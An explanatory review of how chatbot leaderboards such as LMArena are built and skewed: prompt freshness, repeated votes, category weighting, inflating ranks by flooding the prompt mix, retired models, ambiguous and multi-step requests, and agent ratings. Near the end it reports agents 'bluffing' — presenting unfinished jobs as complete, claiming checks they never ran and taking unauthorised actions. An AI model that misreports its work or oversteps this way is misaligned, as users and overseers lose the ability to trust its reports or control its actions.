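LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measured how often people ask something new, using 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted two prompts as duplicates if their lists' similarity was at least 0.7, a threshold they chose by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day.

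When the researchers also looked for matches earlier on the same day, about 65% of prompts were new. (In one place the post gives 65% as the share of repeats, but its other figures make sense only if it is the share of new prompts.) Many of the extra repeats came from people who put the same question to one pair of models after another. This tests several models consistently, but it also gives one person's question more weight.

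Some version of "hi", another common repeat, made up 2.1% of the prompts, and LMArena removes the duplicates before it calculates the ratings. In the 2025 votes, Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of these comparisons, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset, even though the answers to greetings often barely differed. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that easy prompts produce more ties. Perhaps people who type "hi" to test two models feel they ought to choose one.

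Visitors also repeat questions that language models are known to get wrong, such as how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of that question. LMArena noticed that such prompts become more common when a new model comes out. The share of new prompts fell sharply in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and many visitors asked about strawberries. A new model may therefore collect its first votes on an unusual mix of prompts.

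This may also explain the sudden jump in "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues found on 7 August 2024. If many visitors were asking questions they expected both models to get wrong, these votes would have risen even if the voters' standards had not changed.

### Several votes from one conversation

Since May 2025, Arena's visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then reply, and both receive the winning answer as context. Every vote counts towards the ratings, including the roughly 30% cast later in a conversation.

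Votes from one conversation aren't independent, because the same person is judging answers on the same topic after reading the same earlier text. If that person dislikes long answers or has an unusual request, it can affect every vote. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with this formula:

equivalent independent votes = votes / (1 + (votes per conversation − 1) × correlation)

If each conversation has five votes, and votes on the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, then 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 556 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all the votes were independent should be about a third wider.

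Long conversations can also change the prompt mix if they produce more votes than short ones. Suppose visitors hold 100 conversations about models X and Y, 80 with everyday prompts and 20 with multi-step requests. With one vote per conversation, X leads by 35 rating points. If each multi-step conversation produces three votes, multi-step requests account for 60 of 140 votes, or 43%. X then wins 49.3% of the votes and trails by five rating points, although the visitors and their requests are the same.

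LMArena's published category shares count only the first vote in each conversation, to avoid giving long conversations extra weight. Its ratings count all the votes, so the published mix may differ slightly from the mix behind the leaderboard. Using only first votes in the ratings would remove this mismatch but discard most of the evidence about how models handle long conversations. Weighting the votes so that each conversation's total is one would keep that evidence.

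### How far models move between categories

Jung and colleagues ranked the models on Arena by win rate within each category to see how much the mix of prompts matters. The table gives the rank correlation between some of these rankings and the overall one.

| Category | Correlation with overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | Above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
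| Web frontend | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company using only the overall ranking to choose a model for cleaning up spreadsheets could easily have overlooked those three.

Chance probably accounts for some of these differences. An average category has only about 70 decisive votes per model, so a win rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. Jung and colleagues adjusted for small samples, but that can't make up for the missing information. But minimax-m1's result in maths is much too strong to be luck. It won 138 maths comparisons and lost 30, and it ranked first in maths but 19th overall.

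Even in maths, voters don't judge answers only on correctness. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to maths problems with definite solutions, and kept the 2,143 comparisons where the two models agreed. Both answers were correct in 67% of these comparisons, and when both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. A mix with more maths would therefore reward good explanations as well as correct solutions.

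Differences between categories matter most where ratings are close. In the same 2025 votes, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* puts the second- and eighth-placed models only 19 points apart, with overlapping ranges of possible ranks. A modest change in the mix of prompts could reorder them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 44 points ahead of second place, so such a change was much less likely to displace it.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how far deliberately changing the mix of prompts could raise a model's rank. They took about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, found the language in which each model ranked highest, and added up to 10,000 copies of votes in that language. Some models rose 15 places, including Llama 3.1 8B (38th to 23rd with extra Croatian votes) and Reka Core (33rd to 18th with extra Hungarian votes). Choosing prompts by features such as creativity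 or maths, instead of by language, raised models by up to 14 places.

These figures probably overstate the effect of new prompts. A language needed only 20 recorded votes to qualify, and the researchers picked each model's best result from about 40 languages. A model may have done well in Croatian partly by luck, and copying the votes repeats that luck hundreds of times. New Croatian prompts would produce new votes, which might be less favourable. The direction of the result is still sound, and it doesn't require dishonest voting. If a model attracts many users in a language it handles well, those users could raise its rating without meaning to.

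### Choosing the weights

Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. Flooding the site with one kind of prompt would then change the ranking much less. But equal weighting also sets a mix of prompts, and that mix isn't always sensible. For example, if each language formed a group, Scots would count as much as English.

Someone with a particular use in mind can weight the types of prompt to match it. Suppose 1,000 people vote on X and Y, 800 on everyday prompts and 200 on multi-step requests, and a company expects 60% of its own requests to be multi-step. If it calculates X's win rate for each type and combines the two in its own proportions, X's overall win rate falls from 55% to 45%. The margin of error grows from about 3.0 to 4.2 percentage points, because the 200 multi-step votes now carry 60% of the weight. About 500 votes collected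 in the company's proportions would give the same precision.

Jung and colleagues built a website where users select categories of prompts from Arena's data, read samples, set the weights and see how the ranking changes. Reading the samples matters because a category called "education" might contain university physics when the user is building a tutor for teenagers. Changing the weights still can't correct for who voted. Arena's visitors may judge an explanation of school physics differently from the teenagers who would use it.

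### Ratings that depend on the prompt

Weighting works only if each category has enough votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that SQL, a language for querying databases, appeared in only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. To get that many, Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total, and far more to rank models on one particular kind of SQL query.

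Their solution trains a language model to predict the ratings from the text of the prompt. They replaced the layer that normally chooses the next word with one that outputs a strength for each of 130 models. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the strengths now depend on the prompt.

Training used up to 1.5 million Arena prompts and their votes, and adjusted the model's outputs to make those votes as probable as possible. Because similar prompts produce similar outputs, the model can estimate a ranking for a prompt that nobody has voted on.

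To rate models on a whole mix of prompts, Frick and colleagues predict the win rates on each prompt, average them and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the averages. In tests on Chinese and maths prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from actual votes. A company could therefore rank models on a few hundred of its own requests without collecting new votes. But Chinese and maths are large categories with plenty of training data, so these tests don't show that the method works as well for rare requests such as SQL.

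A live test provides the best evidence that the differences between prompts are real. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues put four routers on Arena, each of which predicted the best of 34 models for every prompt and passed the prompt to that model. All four scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model available to them. The best router scored 1,389 points to Gemini's 1,364, a lead it couldn't have gained if the same model had been best for every prompt. But a 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of decisive votes, so choosing a model for each prompt helped only modestly on Arena's mix. The best router's lead over the best single model was larger, at 51 points, when each was scored on its own weakest category.

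*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* uses a simpler formula, which makes it easier to calculate how uncertain each rank is:

strength on a prompt = baseline strength + effect of the prompt's features

Its researchers used about 55,000 Arena votes to compare five older models, with prompt length as the only feature. The table shows the ranks that remained plausible for three of the models.

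| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | 1 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 89–131 | 1 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| 240–351 | 1–2 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| Over 1,127 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The estimated order of the models reverses at several prompt lengths, but the intervals are too wide to confirm any reversal. The formula also makes each model's strength a straight line, and two lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so some reversals may come from the formula rather than the models. For very long prompts, the votes don't establish any order.

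A second analysis, using ten models and Arena's category tags, found a much more certain reversal. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative prompts, while Qwen-Max fell from second to ninth. Grok-4's interval contained only one rank in each case. The researchers calculated these rankings by adding the estimated effects of several tags, which assumes that each tag has the same effect regardless of which other tags a prompt has.

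Most of the other intervals were wide. For example, DeepSeek-R1 came first on problem-solving prompts, but its interval ran from first to eighth. A ranking for a narrow use is more relevant to that use but usually less certain, because it is based on fewer votes.

### Choosing prompts that separate models

Anyone who pays annotators has an incentive to avoid prompts on which two models give equally good answers. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method for this. Both models answered every prompt, and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model had assigned to the words in its answer. Annotators then judged the pairs with the largest differences in these probabilities first.

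For two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, the top fifth of the list produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, it produced 22% fewer. When the researchers compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, the same measure slightly increased ties, though an alternative measure reduced them by about 10%. The method therefore worked best for closely related models, which otherwise tie most often.

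Boubdir and colleagues also found that their prompt order gave the correct Elo ranking early on, while a random order sometimes gave the wrong one after 30% of the prompts. The evidence is weak for Dolly, because the final ratings of its two versions were less than six points apart.

Selecting prompts like this can make a small difference look large, just as dropping ties does. If two models tie on 60 of 100 prompts and the stronger one wins 28 of the other 40, removing the tied prompts raises its lead from 56 to 147 points. The order is still right, but the gap no longer reflects how often a user would notice a difference.

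Prompt selection can also reverse the ranking. X and Y differ more on multi-step requests, where Y wins 65% of the time, than on everyday prompts, where X wins 60%. An evaluator who kept only the multi-step requests because they separated the models best would put Y 108 points ahead, although most users might be better off with X. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method can over-represent some challenges and under-represent areas where models behave alike. They recommend using it to decide which prompts to annotate first, not which to exclude.

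*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Every model got 143 of them right, and every model got another five wrong. A test meant only to rank these models could drop those 148 questions, and a third of the questions provide 69% of the test's power to separate the models. But the 143 easy questions may be the most important part of the test for a bank that wants to know whether a model can handle routine regulation. The same concern applies to the separate rankings for hard or expert prompts that LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* recommends for telling leading models apart.

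Repeatedly selecting models by rating could also influence what developers build. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated models that had several independent skills, and prompts that tested those skills in different proportions. In each round, they added the new model with the highest Elo rating. The models gradually specialised in the skills that the first prompts tested most, because improving those skills raised a model's average score fastest. When the researchers also added the prompt that best separated the existing models, both the prompts and the models became even narrower. Real developers have goals besides a high rating, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

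Liu and colleagues propose a rating method that isn't affected by duplicate prompts. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player chooses prompts that separate the models and two others choose models to compete on them. The ratings come from an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and copies of a prompt share the weight of a single one. But because the game determines the mix of prompts, the ratings no longer estimate how often any particular group of users would prefer one model to another.

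### Retired models and a changing mix

A leaderboard usually keeps the ratings of models it no longer shows to voters, and these ratings can mislead once the mix of prompts changes. Suppose voters compare X and Y only while 20% of prompts are multi-step, and the site then retires X. If the multi-step share later rises to 60%, X stays 35 points ahead of Y on the leaderboard, although it would trail by 35 if people compared the two on current prompts. If the site had kept X and it had received equal numbers of votes under both mixes, the two models would be level.

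Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that retiring one model can also distort the ratings of the others. They simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons used mostly the first task, and the next 1,000 mostly the second. The researchers calculated the Bradley–Terry ranking twice, once with all four models present throughout and once with D retired halfway.

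Retiring D completely changed the ranking, placing B and C too high and A and D too low. B benefited because its early wins against D still counted, while the two were never compared on the task where B would usually have lost. With equal numbers of comparisons on the two tasks, B would have won only 55% of its comparisons with D. After D was retired, B's recorded win rate against it was much closer to 90%, and the Bradley–Terry formula treated that rate as a lasting advantage for B.

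The simulation shows that the problem can happen, but not how large it is on Arena. Singh and colleagues chose win rates that change drastically between tasks, and a real leaderboard has hundreds of models that share opponents. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena. But retirement was very common. The researchers estimated that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing in comparisons without an announcement, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They also criticise Arena's rules on private testing and access to data.

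Retiring models can make the ranking unreliable even when the mix of prompts stays constant, if it breaks the chains of shared opponents that link models that never met. The formula has finite best-fitting ratings only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues used seven models with known strengths and 2,000 comparisons. The ranking was correct when all the models could meet, but four of the seven were misplaced when each model met only a few others.

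Singh and colleagues recommend retiring the lowest-rated 30% of models separately within each group of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models. This would help keep the remaining models connected, but it wouldn't update a retired model's record when the prompts change. A site could bring retired models back for a sample of current prompts, as Chiang and colleagues did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Where that isn't possible, it could weight the old votes so that every pair of models has the same prompt mix. Weighting can't help if a pair was never compared on one kind of prompt, so the site would then need saved answers or new comparisons.

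## Ambiguous and multi-step requests: what they do to a verdict

Even with the right mix of prompts, many verdicts mean little because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to decide between two answers. If someone asks "Is coffee good for you?", an answer about antioxidants may suit most readers but not one with high blood pressure. An annotator who doesn't know who is asking has to imagine a reader, and two annotators may imagine different ones. With multi-step requests, checking every step can take more time than most annotators are willing to spend.

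### What a prompt can leave out

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label 3,580 prompts from five language-model test collections, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena. A prompt could have more than one label.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The words have several readings | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |
| Incomplete | Essential information is missing | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
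| Subjective | The answer depends on opinions or values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Many detailed answers would be valid | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |

Strictly ambiguous prompts are rare; only about 67 of the 3,580 had several readings, while almost ten times as many were incomplete. The true share of ambiguous prompts may be somewhat higher, since GPT-4o would have missed any in which it detected only one meaning. Even so, incomplete prompts provide far more material for testing how models handle unclear requests.

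Each type causes a different problem for annotators. With "What is a transformer?", one annotator may reward an answer about electrical equipment and another an answer about neural networks. Nobody can judge answers to the question about the best team without knowing which league the user meant. The question about philosophers is complete, but annotators' own favourites will influence their verdicts. An open-ended prompt may also be complete, but annotators still have to decide how much detail the user wanted.

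These labels are rough. GPT-4o also labeled 27.46% of the prompts closed-ended, meaning they needed a short, specific answer. That share and the open-ended share add up to more than 100%, so at least 3.6% of the prompts received both labels, which should be mutually exclusive.

### Supplying the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues then tested what happens when annotators know more about the user. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro decide which prompts needed more context, and all three picked 1,881 of them, or 53%. For each of these prompts, a model wrote about nine follow-up questions, each with several possible answers. The coffee prompt, for example, might come with the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important, so roughly a quarter of the added context may not have mattered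 much.

The researchers compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the standard setting, neither the models nor the evaluators saw the context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it, so they judged generic answers against a particular user's needs. In the third, the models saw it too and could adapt their answers. For every pair and setting, three people judged the answers to each of 100 prompts, which produced 2,700 ratings. Five judge models also assessed each pair on the full set of prompts.

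The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a majority preferred each model. The remaining prompts were ties.

| Models | Evaluators | No context | Evaluators see context | Models and evaluators see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40.2 – 48.8 | 40.9 – 50.5 | 52.7 – 33.0 |
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | Judge models | 39.1 – 53.0 | 53.7 – 46.0 | 68.1 – 31.8 |
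| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 58.8 – 37.5 | 45.9 – 36.5 | 55.6 – 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | Judge models | 47.4 – 47.1 | 44.9 – 54.6 | 75.3 – 24.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 38.8 – 54.1 | 36.7 – 50.0 | 49.4 – 34.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | Judge models | 55.2 – 39.2 | 46.7 – 52.9 | 63.9 – 35.9 |

Human evaluators reversed the order of two pairs when both they and the models saw the context. GPT-4o went from losing to Gemini 1.5 Flash to beating it, and Gemma 2 did the same against Jamba 1.5. When only the evaluators saw the context, they kept all three pairs in the same order. These reversals therefore show that GPT-4o and Gemma 2 were better at adapting to a user's stated needs, not that annotators had misjudged the generic answers.

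The human samples are also small. Gemini's original lead over GPT-4o was 40 prompts to 33, which could easily be luck. The judge models assessed far more prompts, and their ranking of the two models changed in all three pairs when only the evaluators saw the context. This is much stronger statistical evidence of a change, but it comes from judge models rather than people.

Context also made evaluators agree more often. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of verdicts that matched the most common verdict on each prompt. Without context, human agreement was between 66% and 71%, depending on the pair of models. That is close to chance, since three people who voted at random and called a tie a fifth of the time would score about 65%. Context raised human agreement by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. It came from comparing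 Claude and Llama when those two models had seen the context too. For that pair, the figures imply that all three people agreed on 34 of the 100 prompts, up from 18. Agreement among judge models rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and every gain was significant.

Part of the human gain may come from the procedure. Annotators who saw the context had to check whether each answer met every stated need before choosing a winner. A checklist probably makes people more consistent even if they learn little about the user from it.

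Evaluators also gave different reasons when they had context. The share based on surface features, such as style, length and tone, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4o classified the reasons and counted clarity and conciseness as surface features, although both can make an answer more useful. The drop is still plausible, because an annotator who knows that the reader has high blood pressure can look for a warning about caffeine. Without that context, the annotator may choose the answer that looks neater.

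All the models in this experiment date from 2024, so their win rates are a poor guide to current models. The problem with the prompts is more likely to have persisted, because better models don't give annotators any more information about who is asking.

### When one answer asks a question

A model can also ask for the missing context, but raters may vote against it for doing so. Suppose someone types "Book a table for the team on Friday." Model A books a table for eight people at seven in the evening. Model B asks how many people are coming and whether they want lunch or dinner.

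An annotator who votes at this point sees that one model has done the job and the other hasn't started. An annotator who didn't write the prompt can't tell whether eight is the right number, so A looks more helpful. If 65% of annotators choose A, it leads by 108 rating points.

Now suppose the user answers B's question, B books the right table, and the annotators judge the finished conversations instead. If A guessed correctly, 90% of them prefer A, because it saved the user a message. If A guessed wrongly, only 20% prefer it, because the user had to notice the mistake and change the booking.

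A's win rate = 90% × chance of a correct guess + 20% × chance of a wrong guess

| Chance that A guesses correctly | A's win rate | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | −173 points |
| 30% | 41% | −63 points |
| 43% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 69% | 139 points |

With these invented numbers, B wins whenever A's guess has less than a 43% chance of being right. The one-turn verdict gives A the same lead in every row. Judging the finished conversation can also favour A. If the team has eight members and always eats at seven, B's question wastes time and B should lose.

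Visitors to Arena typically judge a single exchange, so most votes come too early to show whether a model's clarifying question was worthwhile. If visitors keep chatting before they vote, both models receive the same message. Suppose model A guesses the number of guests and the meal, while model B asks. The reply "Twelve of us, for dinner" answers B's question and corrects A's guess. If B had asked about allergies instead, the user's answer might have made little sense as a reply to A. A fair comparison often needs a separate reply to each model.

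A language model could play the user and write those replies, but its judgment of the result is not yet a good substitute for a person's. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests assistants that work out when a question is worth asking. Simulated users and people agreed on whether the outcome was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations (81%). People were satisfied in 74 of them, so a simulated user that always reported satisfaction would have agreed slightly more often (83%). The simulated users also accepted 7 of the 15 outcomes that people rejected.

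### How people respond to being asked

Clarifying questions seem to make people happier with an assistant and less careful about checking its work. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as arranging a group dinner with a budget, separate bills and one table for everyone. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing a recommendation, and the others saw a recommendation straight away. Each participant received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a participant who wanted to install a smart lock within a week might get one that took two weeks to arrive.

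| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty recommendations | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but the two groups' ratings of how useful the recommendations were did not differ significantly. Part of the rise in acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations for people who had answered questions followed the preferences they had just expressed, while those for the other group matched people's preferences only by chance. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so the questions didn't help people tell the two apart.

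The assistant's questions even seem to have made participants less likely to notice mistakes on the topics it asked about. Participants accepted 60% of the recommendations with such mistakes, compared with 43% of those with mistakes on other topics. Someone whom the assistant has asked about installing a lock may assume that its recommendation accounts for installation.

Zheng and colleagues didn't have participants choose between a model that asked and one that guessed, so their results don't show how often a model loses a vote by asking a question. They do suggest that judging finished conversations could instead give models that ask questions too much credit. To avoid this, annotators would need to check every model's result against the same list of the user's requirements.

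### Why multi-step requests are harder to judge

Suppose a user asks a model to find three suppliers, compare their prices in a table and email the cheapest one. If the model copies one price wrongly, it may email the wrong company, and writing the email well won't correct that mistake.

Because errors carry forward, small differences between models can become large ones. If model A gets each step right 97% of the time and model B 95% of the time, and every step has to be right, their chances of completing a request are:

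| Steps | A | B | Exactly one model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 8% |
| 10 | 74% | 60% | 45% |

When a request has one step, both models usually succeed, and annotators have to choose on style or call a tie. When it has ten steps, one model succeeds and the other fails in nearly half the comparisons, so these requests could be very good at separating models. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that models never correct them. Models sometimes notice their own errors, which would make the difference smaller.

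An annotator can reward the model that handled a request correctly only after finding the other model's mistake. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each evaluated one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six people found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error. These were short texts about everyday decisions, whereas the agents on Arena wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session in one week around June 2026, so someone comparing two such sessions would have about 2,000 lines to check. Trying out a finished website would reveal a broken button but probably not insecure password storage.

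One vote also has to cover every step of a multi-step request. If model A chose the right supplier but wrote a clumsy email, while model B wrote a polite email to the wrong supplier, a single vote can't show the developer which step each model got wrong.

### How models lose track of a conversation

Models do worse when a request arrives in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 self-contained test questions into several short messages. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the melting comes up last, so a model that has already answered "three hours" has to discard that answer.

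Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summaries, using a simulated user who gave at most one new piece of information per turn. Scores fell by an average of 39%. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list left scores at about 95% of their original level, so the rewording caused little of the loss. They found that models answered too early, filled gaps with wrong assumptions and then relied on their earlier attempts.

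The larger change was in consistency. The researchers ran every conversation ten times and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Good runs scored 16% lower than when the models had the whole question at once, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A pairwise vote compares only one run of each model, so the better model will lose more often by chance, and the ranking will need more votes to settle.

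Repeating all the information at the end raised GPT-4o's score but didn't fully restore it. On four of the tasks, the model scored 93.0 with the original question, 59.1 with the split version and 76.6 when the user added that recap to the split version.

Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting the questions lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models also lose accuracy when they can look up documents. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest in that study, still lost an average of 5.4 points on a 100-point measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones.

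Li and colleagues also tested whether earlier answers cause later failures. They took 237 conversations in which splitting the question had lowered the score, replaced one of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged" and let the model continue. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some improvements probably came from rerunning the model. On a sample of conversations with the small model Qwen3-14B, however, replacing an answer helped more than rerunning alone. Most replacements changed nothing, which suggests that the damage usually comes from a few particular answers.

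These losses can change the gap between two models. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), models answered real patients' medical questions and the follow-ups those patients asked. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17.0 points out of 100 on the opening question but by only 8.8 on the second follow-up. Follow-ups may be harder than opening questions, so this result is weaker evidence than the split questions that models lose track. Even so, a leaderboard based mainly on first answers could overstate GPT-5's advantage for patients who ask follow-ups.

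### MultiChallenge

Split questions test whether a model can put scattered facts together. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested other problems that arise in long conversations, using 273 conversations that averaged five turns. The model writes only the last reply, which has to do one of four things:

- follow an instruction from the start of the conversation, such as never suggesting films rated 15 or 18
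- use a personal detail at the right moment, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy when the user asks for dessert recipes
- return to the right earlier version of a schedule and edit it
- stand by an earlier correct answer when the user wrongly assumes something else

*MultiChallenge* included only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed. The best of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4%. By April 2026, the leaders on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard were Muse Spark with 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro with 69.2%. Their confidence intervals overlap, so all three share first place. Some of the rise since 2025 may not be progress, because Scale Labs also changed the judge model and revised 54 conversations. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, found that editing earlier versions was still the hardest task, with a best score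 of 57.5%.

A high Arena rank doesn't guarantee a high MultiChallenge score. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked seventh in Arena's text standings in November 2026, but it scored only 56.0% on MultiChallenge without extended reasoning and 37.2% with maximum reasoning. More reasoning would not normally make a model that much worse, so something besides ability may have lowered the second score.

MultiChallenge also shows how to make long conversations easier to judge. When judge models read the whole conversation and decided whether the last reply was good, they agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. That is worse than tossing a coin, and could happen if the judges approved nearly everything while most replies failed. Agreement rose to 93% when people wrote one yes-or-no question about each conversation's last reply for the judges to answer, such as whether any of the recipes contained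 nuts.

This works because a person has worked out what matters in the conversation, so the judge only has to look for it. It also requires a clear right answer. Gupta and Siegel removed cases where several replies could plausibly be correct, so MultiChallenge tests long conversations but largely avoids ambiguous ones. A request to plan a team dinner might need several such questions, followed by a comparison of the plans that passed.

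### How Arena rates agents

For agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as web search and a command line, Arena has given up pairwise votes. Each session gets one randomly chosen model, and the user may work with it for hundreds of turns. Arena then averages four signals with equal weight:

- **Task completion:** whether the user's last click on a task approved or disapproved of the work
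- **Praise and complaints:** whether the user's messages contained more of one or the other
- **Steerability:** how well the model avoids needing corrections and responds to those it gets
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely the model's own mistakes make a command fail

Because Arena assigns models at random, they should all receive a similar mix of easy and hard tasks. It can therefore estimate a model's effect without having two models do the same work:

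model's effect = average result with that model − average result across all models

If users approve 70% of tasks with one model and 60% on average, that model's effect on task completion is 10 percentage points.

This method treats clarifying questions more fairly than a one-turn vote does. If an agent asks how many people are coming to dinner, Arena counts the user's last verdict on the task, after the agent has had a chance to use the answer. But a scoring rule for long tasks can easily reward the wrong thing. Until 30 September 2026, steerability measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Arena acknowledged that this gave models more chances to pass if they made more mistakes, and no credit for getting things right the first time. The new rule counts every turn that Arena can judge.

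A user's verdict on task completion still depends on what the user notices. Arena found that agents sometimes presented partly finished jobs as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice the missing part may approve the work. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, which tracks false claims of completion and actions that the user hadn't authorised. Some agents had claimed to run checks that they never ran. Arena may also switch to another model when a response is likely to fail, which could make it unclear which model deserves the credit.

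The resulting order differs greatly from the one for everyday chat. The table compares the text standings with Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers about 1.06 million agent sessions and 69 models. Both date from 22 November.

| Model | Text rank | Coding agent rank | Median time per coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 | 13 minutes |
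| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | 9 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | Below 15 | 6 | 19 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 17 minutes |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the coding index by 107 points, although Arena's chat voters placed it 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. The 107 points can't be converted into a win rate because the index doesn't come from pairwise votes. The rankings also use different tasks and methods, so longer tasks can't explain the whole difference.

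Pairwise comparison of multi-step tasks would be expensive. A typical coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $33.11 and takes an hour. To produce a single vote, a second model would have to do the same task and someone would have to check both results.

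## Building a held-out set and keeping it unseen

If developers have trained their models on the long or unclear requests in a test, the results are weak evidence of how those models handle other such requests. The evaluator therefore hides the prompts in a held-out set from developers. Held-out prompts are easy to confuse with fresh prompts, which nobody has asked before, and with hard prompts, which weaker models tend to get wrong.

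A prompt can be fresh, hard or held out without having the other two properties. Most of Arena's prompts are fresh, but they aren't held out, because developers can collect the prompts their models answer. Arena-Hard's prompts are hard, but anyone can read them online. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) describes a set that is both hard and held out. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting, law and primary-care medicine, and each would take an expert one to eight hours.

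New prompts also become less reliably unseen over time. In 2025, LMArena published 140,000 recent conversations, so a prompt that was new that spring could now be in a model's training data.

### What developers can learn from Arena

Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that access to prompts matters. They collected comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. By this count, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none. The method may have misattributed some models. It also covered only the months before Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested more variants at other times.

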